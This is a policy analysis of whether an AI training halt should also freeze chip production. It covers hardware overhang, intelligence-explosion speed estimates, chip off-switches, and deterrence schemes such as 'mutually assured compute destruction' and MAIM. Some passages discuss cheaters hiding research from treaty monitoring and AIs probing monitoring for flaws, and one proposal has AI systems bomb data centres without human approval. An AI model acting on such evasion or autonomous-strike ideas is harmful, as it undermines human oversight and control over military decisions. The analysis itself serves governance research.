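SMIC makes the 950PR with its N+3 process, and TrendForce has estimated that only about 20 percent of the dies work. Yields on a new process can change by several points as engineers improve it. If the yield on 10,000 wafers a month rose from 20 to 25 percent and the plant reported only 22 percent, it could hide 18,000 working dies each month. Inspectors could still catch this by sampling the scrap, but they would have to keep track of 468,000 pieces.

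A freeze on AI chips would not close SMIC's advanced lines, because they also make Huawei's Kirin chips, which go mostly into phones and similar devices. Huawei has shipped more than 100 million products with these chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips* (2026). SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts SMIC's advanced capacity at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. If SMIC switched 1 percent of its 2026 capacity to AI chips, it could make about 7,200 working dies a month, assuming 60 dies per wafer and a 20 percent yield. Satellites and electricity meters would not detect such a small change, so inspectors would have to visit the fabs, including those SemiAnalysis says Huawei is building.

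China might also object more strongly to a freeze than to inspections, even though a closed plant would be easier to check than a working one. Fifteen Chinese chip designers are competing for SMIC's limited capacity, as Liang and Li (2026) report in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*. Huawei plans to launch two new AI chips in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). A freeze would stop these chips from being made while China was still far behind.

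### How quickly an idle plant could restart

A freeze would be worth less if factories could quickly resume production. How quickly they could do so depends mainly on what the plants and their staff did during the freeze.

A fab that had switched to phone chips would be the fastest to restart AI chip production. Its engineers would still be using the same machines every day, so it would need only the right masks and materials. But an advanced wafer takes about three months to go through a fab, packaging and testing take several more weeks, and finished chips can take three to six months after delivery to start running. The first new chips would therefore start running seven to ten months after the decision to restart.

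An idle fab would take longer to produce chips because technicians would have to clean and adjust hundreds of machines and then bring the yield back up. Restarting it should still be quicker than building a new fab, let alone rebuilding a dismantled supply chain. Staffing might be the greatest difficulty. After a year, most of the old engineers could probably return, but after ten, many would have retired or forgotten the details. The fab would also need its suppliers to still be in business, including ASML to service the lithography machines.

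The cheapest kind of freeze would therefore be the easiest to reverse, because continued phone-chip production would pay for the machines and keep the engineers in practice. Governments could slow a restart by storing the AI chip masks under joint seal and closing the memory and packaging lines.

Inspectors at a closed plant would probably notice a restart within days, months before the new chips could be used. If production had never stopped, a government that left the agreement could seize finished chips from the factory on the first day and keep making more. Under either policy, it could immediately start using the chips already in its data centres.

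## How much faster AI would advance if chips had piled up

How much a government could gain from those chips depends on how far extra computing power speeds up AI development. People who worry about a hardware overhang reason as follows:

1. Factories keep making chips during the halt, and owners use them for permitted work such as inference.
2. The limit on training stays in place, so developers can't use the growing stock to build better models.
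3. The limit suddenly disappears, because governments repeal it, the agreement collapses or one party breaks out.
4. Developers switch the accumulated chips to training and research, and AI then improves much faster than it would have without the halt.

A production freeze would prevent chips from piling up. Even without a freeze, nobody could suddenly put the stockpile to use if the halt held or governments lifted it slowly.

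Developers might also be unable to catch up. *Cruxes for overhang*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, compares two simple models. If capability depends mainly on computing power, developers could quickly reach the level they would have reached without a halt. If each advance depends on lessons from the one before, they would restart at the old pace, and a five-year halt would leave them five years behind. AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere in between. A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had tried one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, and a halt would prevent that practice. A halt would also interrupt the cycle in which better models bring in money and speed up research.

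### Forethought's figures for Plan A

Forethought calculates what would happen if Plan A collapsed and an intelligence explosion followed. The last column assumes that the explosion would have taken a year with the chips of 2030:

| Collapse at the start of | Computing power, compared with 2030 | Speed of the explosion | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks |
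| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours |

The calculation assumes that each tenfold increase in computing power makes the explosion five times faster. Two such increases make it 5² = 25 times faster, and four make it 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which Forethought rounds to 600. In general, if computing power grows by a factor of *k*, the speed rises by a factor of about *k*^0.7.

The growth figures come from AI Futures Project, which projects that the stock of chips will grow about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040. Forethought uses the middle of the later range. Growth at the low end would make the intelligence explosion about 240 times faster by 2040, and growth at the high end would make it about 1,600 times faster.

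Fivefold growth would be unusually fast. Total computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts current growth at about 2.2-fold a year and expects it to fall to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Plan A's faster growth presumably depends on AI systems and robots helping to build factories. If growth stayed at 2.2-fold a year for three years, computing power would rise about elevenfold, and the explosion would be about 5 times faster instead of 25.

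The fivefold speed-up is also an estimate by AI Futures Project, since nobody has observed an intelligence explosion to measure. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) assumes a weaker effect, in which research computing power must quadruple to double the pace of progress. A tenfold increase would then make progress about 3.2 times faster. With Plan A's growth, the explosion would be 10 times faster in 2033, taking about five weeks, and 100 times faster in 2040, taking about four days. Either pace would be alarming, but by 2040 the speeds predicted under the two assumptions differ by a factor of six.

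A reader of the Forethought critique on LessWrong objected that some research takes time however many chips are available, such as an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. Suppose such delays made up a tenth of the year's work. If everything else went 25 times faster, the explosion would take about 50 days, and at 625 times faster it would take about 37. On that assumption, the chips added after 2033 would make little further difference, and the explosion would never be over in a day. AI systems might find ways around many delays, but they would need time to test those methods too.

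The year-long explosion might not happen. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* estimates a roughly 60 percent chance that software progress would accelerate after AI took over AI research. Otherwise, there might be no explosion for extra chips to shorten, though they might help start one.

### How far computing power limits research

AI researchers need chips for their experiments, but they could sometimes make up for a shortage by choosing experiments more carefully. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power. Its main model finds that labour can replace it easily. An alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on leading AI models, finds that extra labour achieves little without proportionally more chips. Neither estimate is conclusive,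 because the data on wages and research computing were limited.

If the alternative model is right, a production freeze would be a strong safeguard, because a shortage of chips would hold back even a huge AI workforce. Letting chips pile up would remove that limit. If the main model is right, AI could advance quickly with the chips that already exist, and a freeze would achieve less. It would still have some effect, because the AIs doing the research also run on chips.

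*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives another reason to think that chips matter a lot. It measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete, and its theoretical model implies that halving the growth rate of computing power would halve the growth rate of task length. In the Llama and Qwen model families, models trained with more computation could do longer tasks, and the relationship was about the same in both families. This fits the theory, but it isn't direct evidence of what would happen if growth stopped, because computing power for research and training has so far grown steadily.

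*Agreements Have a Clock* makes it possible to compare different production policies. In its model, computing power quadruples every year, and AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Suppose governments imposed a two-year halt at the start of those 18 months. The model's equations give these times for the same progress once the halt ended:

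| What happens to the stock of chips | Time after the halt |
|---|---|
| Quadruples every year, during and after the halt | 6.5 months |
| Grows 10 percent a year during the halt, then quadruples every year | 17 months |
| Stays fixed during the halt, then quadruples every year | 18 months |
| Stays fixed during and after the halt | 32 months |

Even with unlimited production, superhuman AI would arrive about a year later than it would have without the halt. But people would have about a third as long to notice and respond to each advance along the way. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have at least 18 months, and probably longer, because new chips would take months to arrive.

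*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) implies that a chip overhang could sometimes reduce risk by speeding up progress after a halt. The paper models a pause during which researchers learn nothing about safety. Waiting adds risk because a capable AI model already exists, but faster progress afterwards shortens the time spent with each of the later, more dangerous models. The two effects are equal if the pause begins 12.8 months into the rapid progress, and a later pause increases total risk.

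That result would not hold if doubling the speed more than doubled the danger at each moment. This seems quite likely if safety depends mainly on people having time to study each new model. Most supporters of a halt want it to provide that time, so they have good reason to fear a rapid catch-up.

### More chips, better chips and unused algorithms

An overhang can contain more than a pile of chips. Engineers might also design better chips during a halt, and researchers might find algorithms that they could not yet use in large training runs. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates how much each source of progress has been adding per year:

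| Source of progress | Yearly gain | When developers could use it after a halt | Effect of a production freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| More spending on chips | 2.5 times | At once, if the chips are installed | Stops it |
| Better chips | 1.5 times | Months later, once factories have made them | Keeps them out of use, but allows design work |
| Better algorithms | 3 times | At once, though they may need testing | Does not stop it directly |

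These gains multiply. Over three years at the same rates, they would equal having about 1,400 times as much computing power. A production freeze would remove the hardware gains, leaving a factor of 27 from algorithms, though that figure is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of two to six times a year for algorithmic progress, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60.

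A halt would probably slow progress on algorithms, because researchers often need large runs to find out which ideas work. Some ideas also help only at scale. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, experiments found that switching from an older design to the transformer helped as much as using about 6 times the computing power in runs of 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 28 times at 10¹⁷. At the scale its inventors used in 2017, the estimated gain was 91 times. A method invented during a halt might therefore look unimpressive until someone tried it in a large run.

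Chips and algorithms would reinforce each other once training resumed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until developers have enough computing power to use them. In that case, freezing chip production would also limit how much developers gained from new algorithms.

A freeze can't remove the overhang that a strict training limit creates on its first day. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could already far exceed the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A freeze would stop new chips from adding to the overhang, but governments would have to remove existing chips to eliminate it.

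### Overhangs in other technologies

If overhangs are common, they should appear in other technologies. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search for cases in which something external stopped progress, the technology's main input kept improving, and progress then rapidly returned to its old trend. The search covered several hundred graphs from a database with 135 entries and from 21 case studies of sudden technological progress.

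The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers could not easily get these engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and record speeds rose very fast for two years, but they did not quite return to the earlier trend, and progress soon stopped again.

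Other cases fit less well. Optical cables caught up with their old trend after a pause, but the delay came from a technical problem that engineers had to solve, so it is weak evidence about bans. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which is not evidence that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

The navies of the 1920s and 1930s are a disputed example of an overhang. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the great powers' battleships until it expired in 1936. By one count, the tonnage of the US Navy rose almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. Aircraft improved greatly while the treaty was in force, which made the new carriers far more useful. The researcher who ran the original search examined this case and found signs of an overhang in the American figures and perhaps the Italian ones, but not in those of the other great powers. The data were poor, and some figures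 were apparently wrong by a factor of ten.

The United States built those ships mainly because it was at war, so they are weak evidence that the treaty caused a surge. Still, a training halt might also collapse during a crisis, and governments would then have a similar reason to spend heavily on whatever the agreement had restricted.

AI Impacts concludes that an overhang is possible but that we shouldn't expect one by default. But its search is more informative about better inputs than about stockpiles. Someone who wanted to break the land speed record had to obtain a jet engine and build a car around it, whereas a government with a million chips in working data centres would already have what it needed.

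AI Impacts also argues that governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974, for example, American scientists temporarily stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. This pattern makes a sudden repeal less likely, but it is less reassuring for a treaty between rivals, because one of them could break it.

### Whether a halt would reduce demand for chips

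Chips would pile up more slowly if a halt made people buy fewer of them. Land-speed teams bought so few jet engines that losing their business made no difference to manufacturers, but AI developers are among the largest buyers of Nvidia's chips, and AI is the only use for Google's TPUs. AI Impacts therefore expects a halt to slow investment in chips. It also expects a halt to drive away investors and talented researchers who had expected rapid progress.

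Demand for existing models would offset at least part of this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that much of the world's AI computing power belongs to users other than the leading AI companies, who need it for work such as image generation, biology, robotics and recommendation systems. But those companies are becoming more important buyers. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that the world's total tripled.

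A halt would also free the chips that companies now use for large training runs. Suppose these were half of all AI chips, and that owners could switch them to serving customers. Capacity for customers would double immediately. If demand tripled every year, it would fill the extra capacity in under eight months. If demand grew by 50 percent a year, filling it would take about 20 months, and orders for new chips might slump in the meantime. Half is only an illustration, and is probably too high, because a halt would leave smaller training runs and other research legal.

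Customers might also lose some interest if models stopped improving. But companies are still finding uses for the models they have, and some already ration access to them. Demand therefore seems more likely to dip and then grow again than to collapse permanently.

Any fall in investment would reduce the supply of chips only gradually, because nearly finished factories would still open during the first years of a halt. If investment stayed low, the shortage would appear later, so it would help a ten-year halt more than a two-year one.

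Long construction times normally slow AI development too. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning a project and using the result. A developer with chips already running could skip that wait. This is a strong reason to expect faster progress after a halt if chip production had continued than if it had stopped, even if developers never fully caught up.

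### How a production cap or a gradual return would help

Forethought's alarming figures depend mostly on production growing year after year. The next table compares four policies over a five-year halt, starting with the 50 million H100-equivalents that probably exist at the end of 2026. It gives the speed of later progress under AI Futures Project's estimate and under the weaker effect in *Agreements Have a Clock*:

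| Production during the halt | Growth in the stock | Speed-up, AI Futures Project | Speed-up, *Agreements Have a Clock* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year | 100 times | 25 times | 10 times |
| Factories hold output at its late-2026 level | 4 times | 2.6 times | 2 times |
| Cap allows replacements and 10 percent growth a year | 1.6 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| Cap allows replacements only | None | None | None |

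Holding chip output steady would prevent most of the speed-up. A cap on growth would prevent nearly as much of it as a freeze, while letting owners replace old chips. For preventing the speed-up, whether production has an effective limit matters much more than whether it stops completely. MIRI's draft treaty makes the cap optional, so it would not guarantee such a limit.

Governments could also raise the training limit gradually, which AI Impacts prefers to ending it suddenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts recent growth in the computation used for the largest training runs at about fivefold a year. If the limit rose at that rate, developers would need almost three years to make full use of a hundredfold increase in chips. But the same chips could run a vast number of AI systems doing research long before then, so governments would need to limit that use as well.

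A gradual return to training works only while the parties cooperate. If the agreement broke down, nobody would enforce the rising ceiling, but a production cap would already have kept the stock of chips small.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, accepts much of this concern. It warns that if the deal collapsed, the accumulated chips could easily create "more risk than if no slowdown had happened at all". The author still puts the chance of a great future at 95 percent after ten years of Plan A carried out well, compared with 50 percent after a crude ten-year slowdown enforced by harsh limits on computing power and 20 percent after no slowdown. These numbers are personal guesses, and the 95 percent figure assumes that the deal survives. The author wants to expand chip production only if governments prepare in advance to destroy the new chips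 should the deal fail.

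## Whether the new chips could be disabled if the halt broke down

Chips made during a halt would matter much less if governments could switch them off or destroy them when the halt failed. AI Futures Project relies on this in Plan A, which would allow an enormous expansion of the chip stock. Under a scheme it calls "mutually assured compute destruction", the United States and China would each be able to destroy the data centres that the other built after the deal. If they did, some chips would survive on both sides, leaving each country roughly where it was before the deal.

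### Codes and locations

Kokotajlo described two methods to 80,000 Hours and recommends using both. One is a form of chip licensing in which the rival power issues the licences. American chips would need regular codes from China to keep working, and Chinese chips would need them from the United States. Either country could then disable the other's chips without using military force. If the chips could restart, the rival could resume sending codes once the violator backed down.

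Engineers would have to decide how long each code lasts. If codes expired within minutes, a broken cable could shut down every business that depended on the chips. If they lasted 24 hours, a site with 100,000 H100s could, before shutting down, perform more than three times the computation that MIRI's draft treaty allows for a training run.

The chips would also have to resist tampering by the government that owned them, so a dependable off switch may not be ready before late 2032.

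Kokotajlo's other method needs no new technology. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, on China's border, and China would build its new ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each country's troops would move in on the other's data centres, and he expects the staff to destroy the chips to keep them from being captured. He prefers this to missile strikes on data centres near Washington, which could start a world war.

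The sites need to be close to the rival, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*. If they were further away, the two countries might fight over them, one might successfully defend its chips, or neither might bother to attack.

Canadians might not want to host data centres that would be a target. Kokotajlo replies that other countries would volunteer in return for money, influence or part ownership. But a host could seize or destroy the data centres, and he admits that talks over who should have this power could fail.

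Electricity is another difficulty. A reader of AI Futures Project's announcement, relying on a chatbot, put Mongolia's grid capacity at about 2 gigawatts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the largest AI supercomputer will need 9 gigawatts by 2030 if past trends continue. The project's team replied that developers would build new power stations alongside the data centres. Until the stations were ready, new chips would have to stay in storage or go to domestic sites, where a rival could reach them only with missiles or sabotage.

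### Noticing a violation in time

In Forethought's critique, Davidson sees three problems with the scheme. The first is that the rival might notice a violation too late. With Plan A's stock of chips, an intelligence explosion might take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040, while the rival might need several days to detect it. Even if the rival destroyed the data centres halfway through, the violator could already have copied out its new model and algorithms, and would start the race to rebuild with a large lead.

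Kokotajlo answers that rivals would see a dangerous experiment in the public research logs almost at once. This should work well against a company that breaks the rules openly, but a government that planned to cheat would try to falsify the logs or hide its research in permitted traffic. Another reader of the AI Futures Project announcement points out that the plan sets a numerical target for verifying chips but gives no comparable figure for how much information a cheat could hide in monitored channels.

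Davidson adds that a violator could use millions of expert-level AIs to search for flaws in the monitoring. He suggests making AI systems everywhere refuse such work, but admits that engineers would need much the same research to strengthen the monitoring.

Slow detection is mainly a problem if the stock of chips has grown quickly. Suppose an intelligence explosion would take a year with the chips that existed when a halt began. AI Futures Project's estimate of how computing power affects the explosion's speed implies that it would take about two weeks after five years of 2.5-fold annual growth, but about 20 weeks if factories had held their output steady. A week's delay in detection would use up half of the available time after the fast growth, and a twentieth after the steady output.

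### Reaching the chips before the violator can protect them

A violator would have time to prepare. Davidson warns that it could secretly disable the off switches, disrupt the rival's armed forces and fly in troops to defend its data centres. He suggests banning each country's forces from the region around its own sites. Combining codes with vulnerable locations would also help, because the violator would have to defeat both.

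The location of data centres becomes a harder problem with more than two powers. If Europe caught up, some of its data centres might be within American reach and others within Chinese reach. The United States could not destroy them all by itself, so it would have to trust China to destroy the rest. China and Europe could also break the deal together. This is a serious gap because, under Plan A, 45 percent of the world's computing power is outside the United States and China by 2040.

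Destruction would also have to be nearly complete. The table below takes the earlier production policies for a five-year halt and assumes that governments try to return to the original amount of computing power. In the last column, a tenth of the computing power they try to disable survives:

| Production during the halt | Stock when the halt fails | Share to disable | Stock left if a tenth of that share survives |
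|---|---|---|---|
| Stock grows 2.5-fold a year | 100 times the original | 99% | 11 times the original |
| Factories hold output steady | 4 times | 75% | 1.3 times |
| Cap allows 10 percent growth a year | 1.6 times | 38% | 1.06 times |
| Factories make no AI chips | No more than the original | None | No more than the original |

An imperfect off switch could therefore be good enough under a production cap, but not after years of rapid growth.

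### Whether a government would pay the price

Davidson worries most that governments would be able to destroy the chips but would choose not to. The scheme's name recalls mutually assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers won't attack because each expects the other to retaliate. But Plan A requires a government to be willing to attack its rival's data centres after a violation, knowing that it will probably lose its own, so fear of retaliation would protect the violator.

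If the United States broke the deal and China attacked as planned, both countries would lose their new data centres. Both would keep them if China joined the race instead. Let *C* be the harm to China from losing its chips, *D* the damage from an AI disaster, and *q* and *r* the chances of that disaster without and with the attack. Attacking makes sense for China if (*q* − *r*)*D* is greater than *C*. If an attack would cut the risk from 30 to 10 percent, the disaster must be more than five times as bad as losing the chips, and more than 50 times as bad if the cut is from 3 to 1 percent.

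Leaders who feared human extinction would probably still act. But their successors might consider the risk small or spend several days arguing about it.

Carrying out the threat would also become more destructive over time. A violator might quickly rebuild destroyed data centres, so Plan A also places AI chip factories and robots in zones that the rival can destroy. Davidson argues that by the late 2030s, carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

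Kokotajlo agrees that the cost would be huge, and considers this useful because governments might otherwise disable a rival's chips over a tariff. He wants them to do it only to prevent something they fear even more, and to use ordinary diplomacy for lesser disputes. Permission messages would give governments a switch they could easily reverse, which would make the threat more believable but also more tempting to misuse.

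Kokotajlo also concedes that a bluff might fail. In his example, a new American president supports companies that claim to have found a safe route to superintelligence. Other governments doubt the claim, but not strongly enough to wreck their economies over it, so the companies go ahead. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be better than no deal, because researchers would have had several more years to study the risks. A freeze could also provide those years without the extra chips, though researchers would have less help from advanced AI.

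Davidson suggests that, as the stock of chips grew, governments could authorise highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval when they detected a violation. This would prevent hesitation, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world's economy. The proposal would also conflict with the agreement that, according to Bessent, Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

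Governments would also need to agree on what would justify an attack. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A describes the stalemate over chips in detail but includes no decision procedures. Without them, a government might have only hours to decide whether a disputed experiment justified destroying data centres.

### What each country would keep

Each country would have some chips in **cold storage**, a reserve that would survive the destruction. The reserves would follow the balance of computing power before the deal, which greatly favours the United States:

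| | United States | China | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing power in 2040 under Plan A | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% |

Before the halt broke down, the United States would have less than twice as much computing power as China. After both sides had destroyed the new chips, it would have ten times as much. Destroying the chips to punish a violation would therefore restore the United States' old lead, even if the United States had committed the violation. The threat would probably deter China more than the United States.

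Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask for a larger reserve, and they could dispute the starting figures. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributed about 75 percent of the computing power in its dataset to the United States and 15 percent to China. Europe 2031 cites a Chinese share of around 11 percent, measured by power capacity. If the reserves totalled 200 million H100-equivalents, a Chinese share of 15 percent would be 14 million larger than a share of 8 percent.

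Davidson has the opposite concern, that China would enter the race in a much stronger position than today if the deal collapsed and nobody destroyed the chips. Even if both sides destroyed them, China would keep the algorithms and probably the chip technology it had gained. He fears that a Chinese victory would lead to a global dictatorship, but calls this objection "far from decisive". A production freeze would roughly preserve the American lead from the beginning, which might reassure Washington but would give Beijing a reason to refuse.

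*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests adding large numbers of chips with the weights of one approved, safer model built into the hardware, so that they can run no other model. These chips might suit a training halt even better than they suit Plan A, since the permitted models would not change for years. Factories could make them for everyday use, which would leave far fewer chips to disable if the halt broke down. Manufacturers would still have to design them, and governments would have to be sure that running many copies of the chosen model was safe.

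### An earlier plan based on sabotage

**Mutual Assured AI Malfunction** (MAIM), a deterrence proposal from 2025, has a narrower target, which is a rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. A government that saw such a project would sabotage it, perhaps first with a cyberattack and then, if that failed, with missiles. To keep the conflict under control, governments would explain in advance how they might escalate, place data centres far from cities and let each other see what happened inside.

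MAIM has much in common with Plan A, but disabling one project, as MAIM proposes, would do far less damage than destroying most of two countries' chips, as Plan A does, so the threat might be easier to believe. But the violator could try again with its remaining chips, and a large stock would give it more chances. MAIM needs no special chips or foreign data centres, so governments could use it to support a freeze.

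### How long a violator would have to wait for chips

Even if governments disabled every new chip, working factories could soon replace them. At the late-2026 rate of 40 million H100-equivalents a year, a single day's output would be about 110,000, enough to pass the draft treaty's training limit within hours once installed. The delay before a breakout therefore depends on the factories as well as the data centres:

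| What the violator has | Likely wait before a large training run |
|---|---|
| Working chips in its own data centres | None |
| No usable chips, but factories still making them | Normally three to six months after delivery |
| No usable chips, and factories making phone chips | Seven to ten months |
| No usable chips, and no advanced chip industry | Ten years or more |

The last row follows MIRI's estimate for replicating today's supply chain. China's experience makes that estimate plausible. A reader of the AI Futures Project announcement cites reports that a Chinese team, including former ASML engineers, completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet lithography machine in 2025 after about six years of work. The machine had not yet made a working chip, and the government was aiming for 2028. A country rebuilding a dismantled industry would have more knowledge, but it could not buy parts from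 foreign suppliers that had also closed.

MIRI's draft treaty accepts less than that decade of warning before a breakout so that people can keep using existing models and governments have more reason to sign. A production freeze wouldn't provide a decade of warning either, unless governments also removed the existing chips and dismantled the factories.

### When a freeze would be safer

A freeze would be safer if the new chips survived a breakdown of the halt because the rival noticed too late, failed to reach them or decided not to disable them. If detection, access and willingness each had an independent 80 percent chance of going as planned, all three would do so only about half the time. A freeze would also avoid the risk that a rival could use the off switch by mistake or as blackmail.

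If the scheme worked perfectly, a freeze would leave only slightly fewer working chips than continued production, and people could have used the extra chips in the meantime. The violator's factories would also have to be shut down, or the freeze's advantage would soon return.

A freeze would not help much against a violator that needed only existing chips. Today's large data centres and the chips in cold storage could be used to exceed the draft treaty's limit under either policy. A freeze also would not stop a secret project that already had enough hidden chips, or one that found an algorithm needing very few.

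*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates around a 20 percent chance that a secret project would overtake Plan A within ten years, and roughly even odds that the deal would collapse or seriously weaken. If those guesses are roughly right, governments should worry more about what happens to the declared chips after a collapse than about hidden chips. A freeze could greatly reduce the risk from declared chips but would do little about hidden ones.
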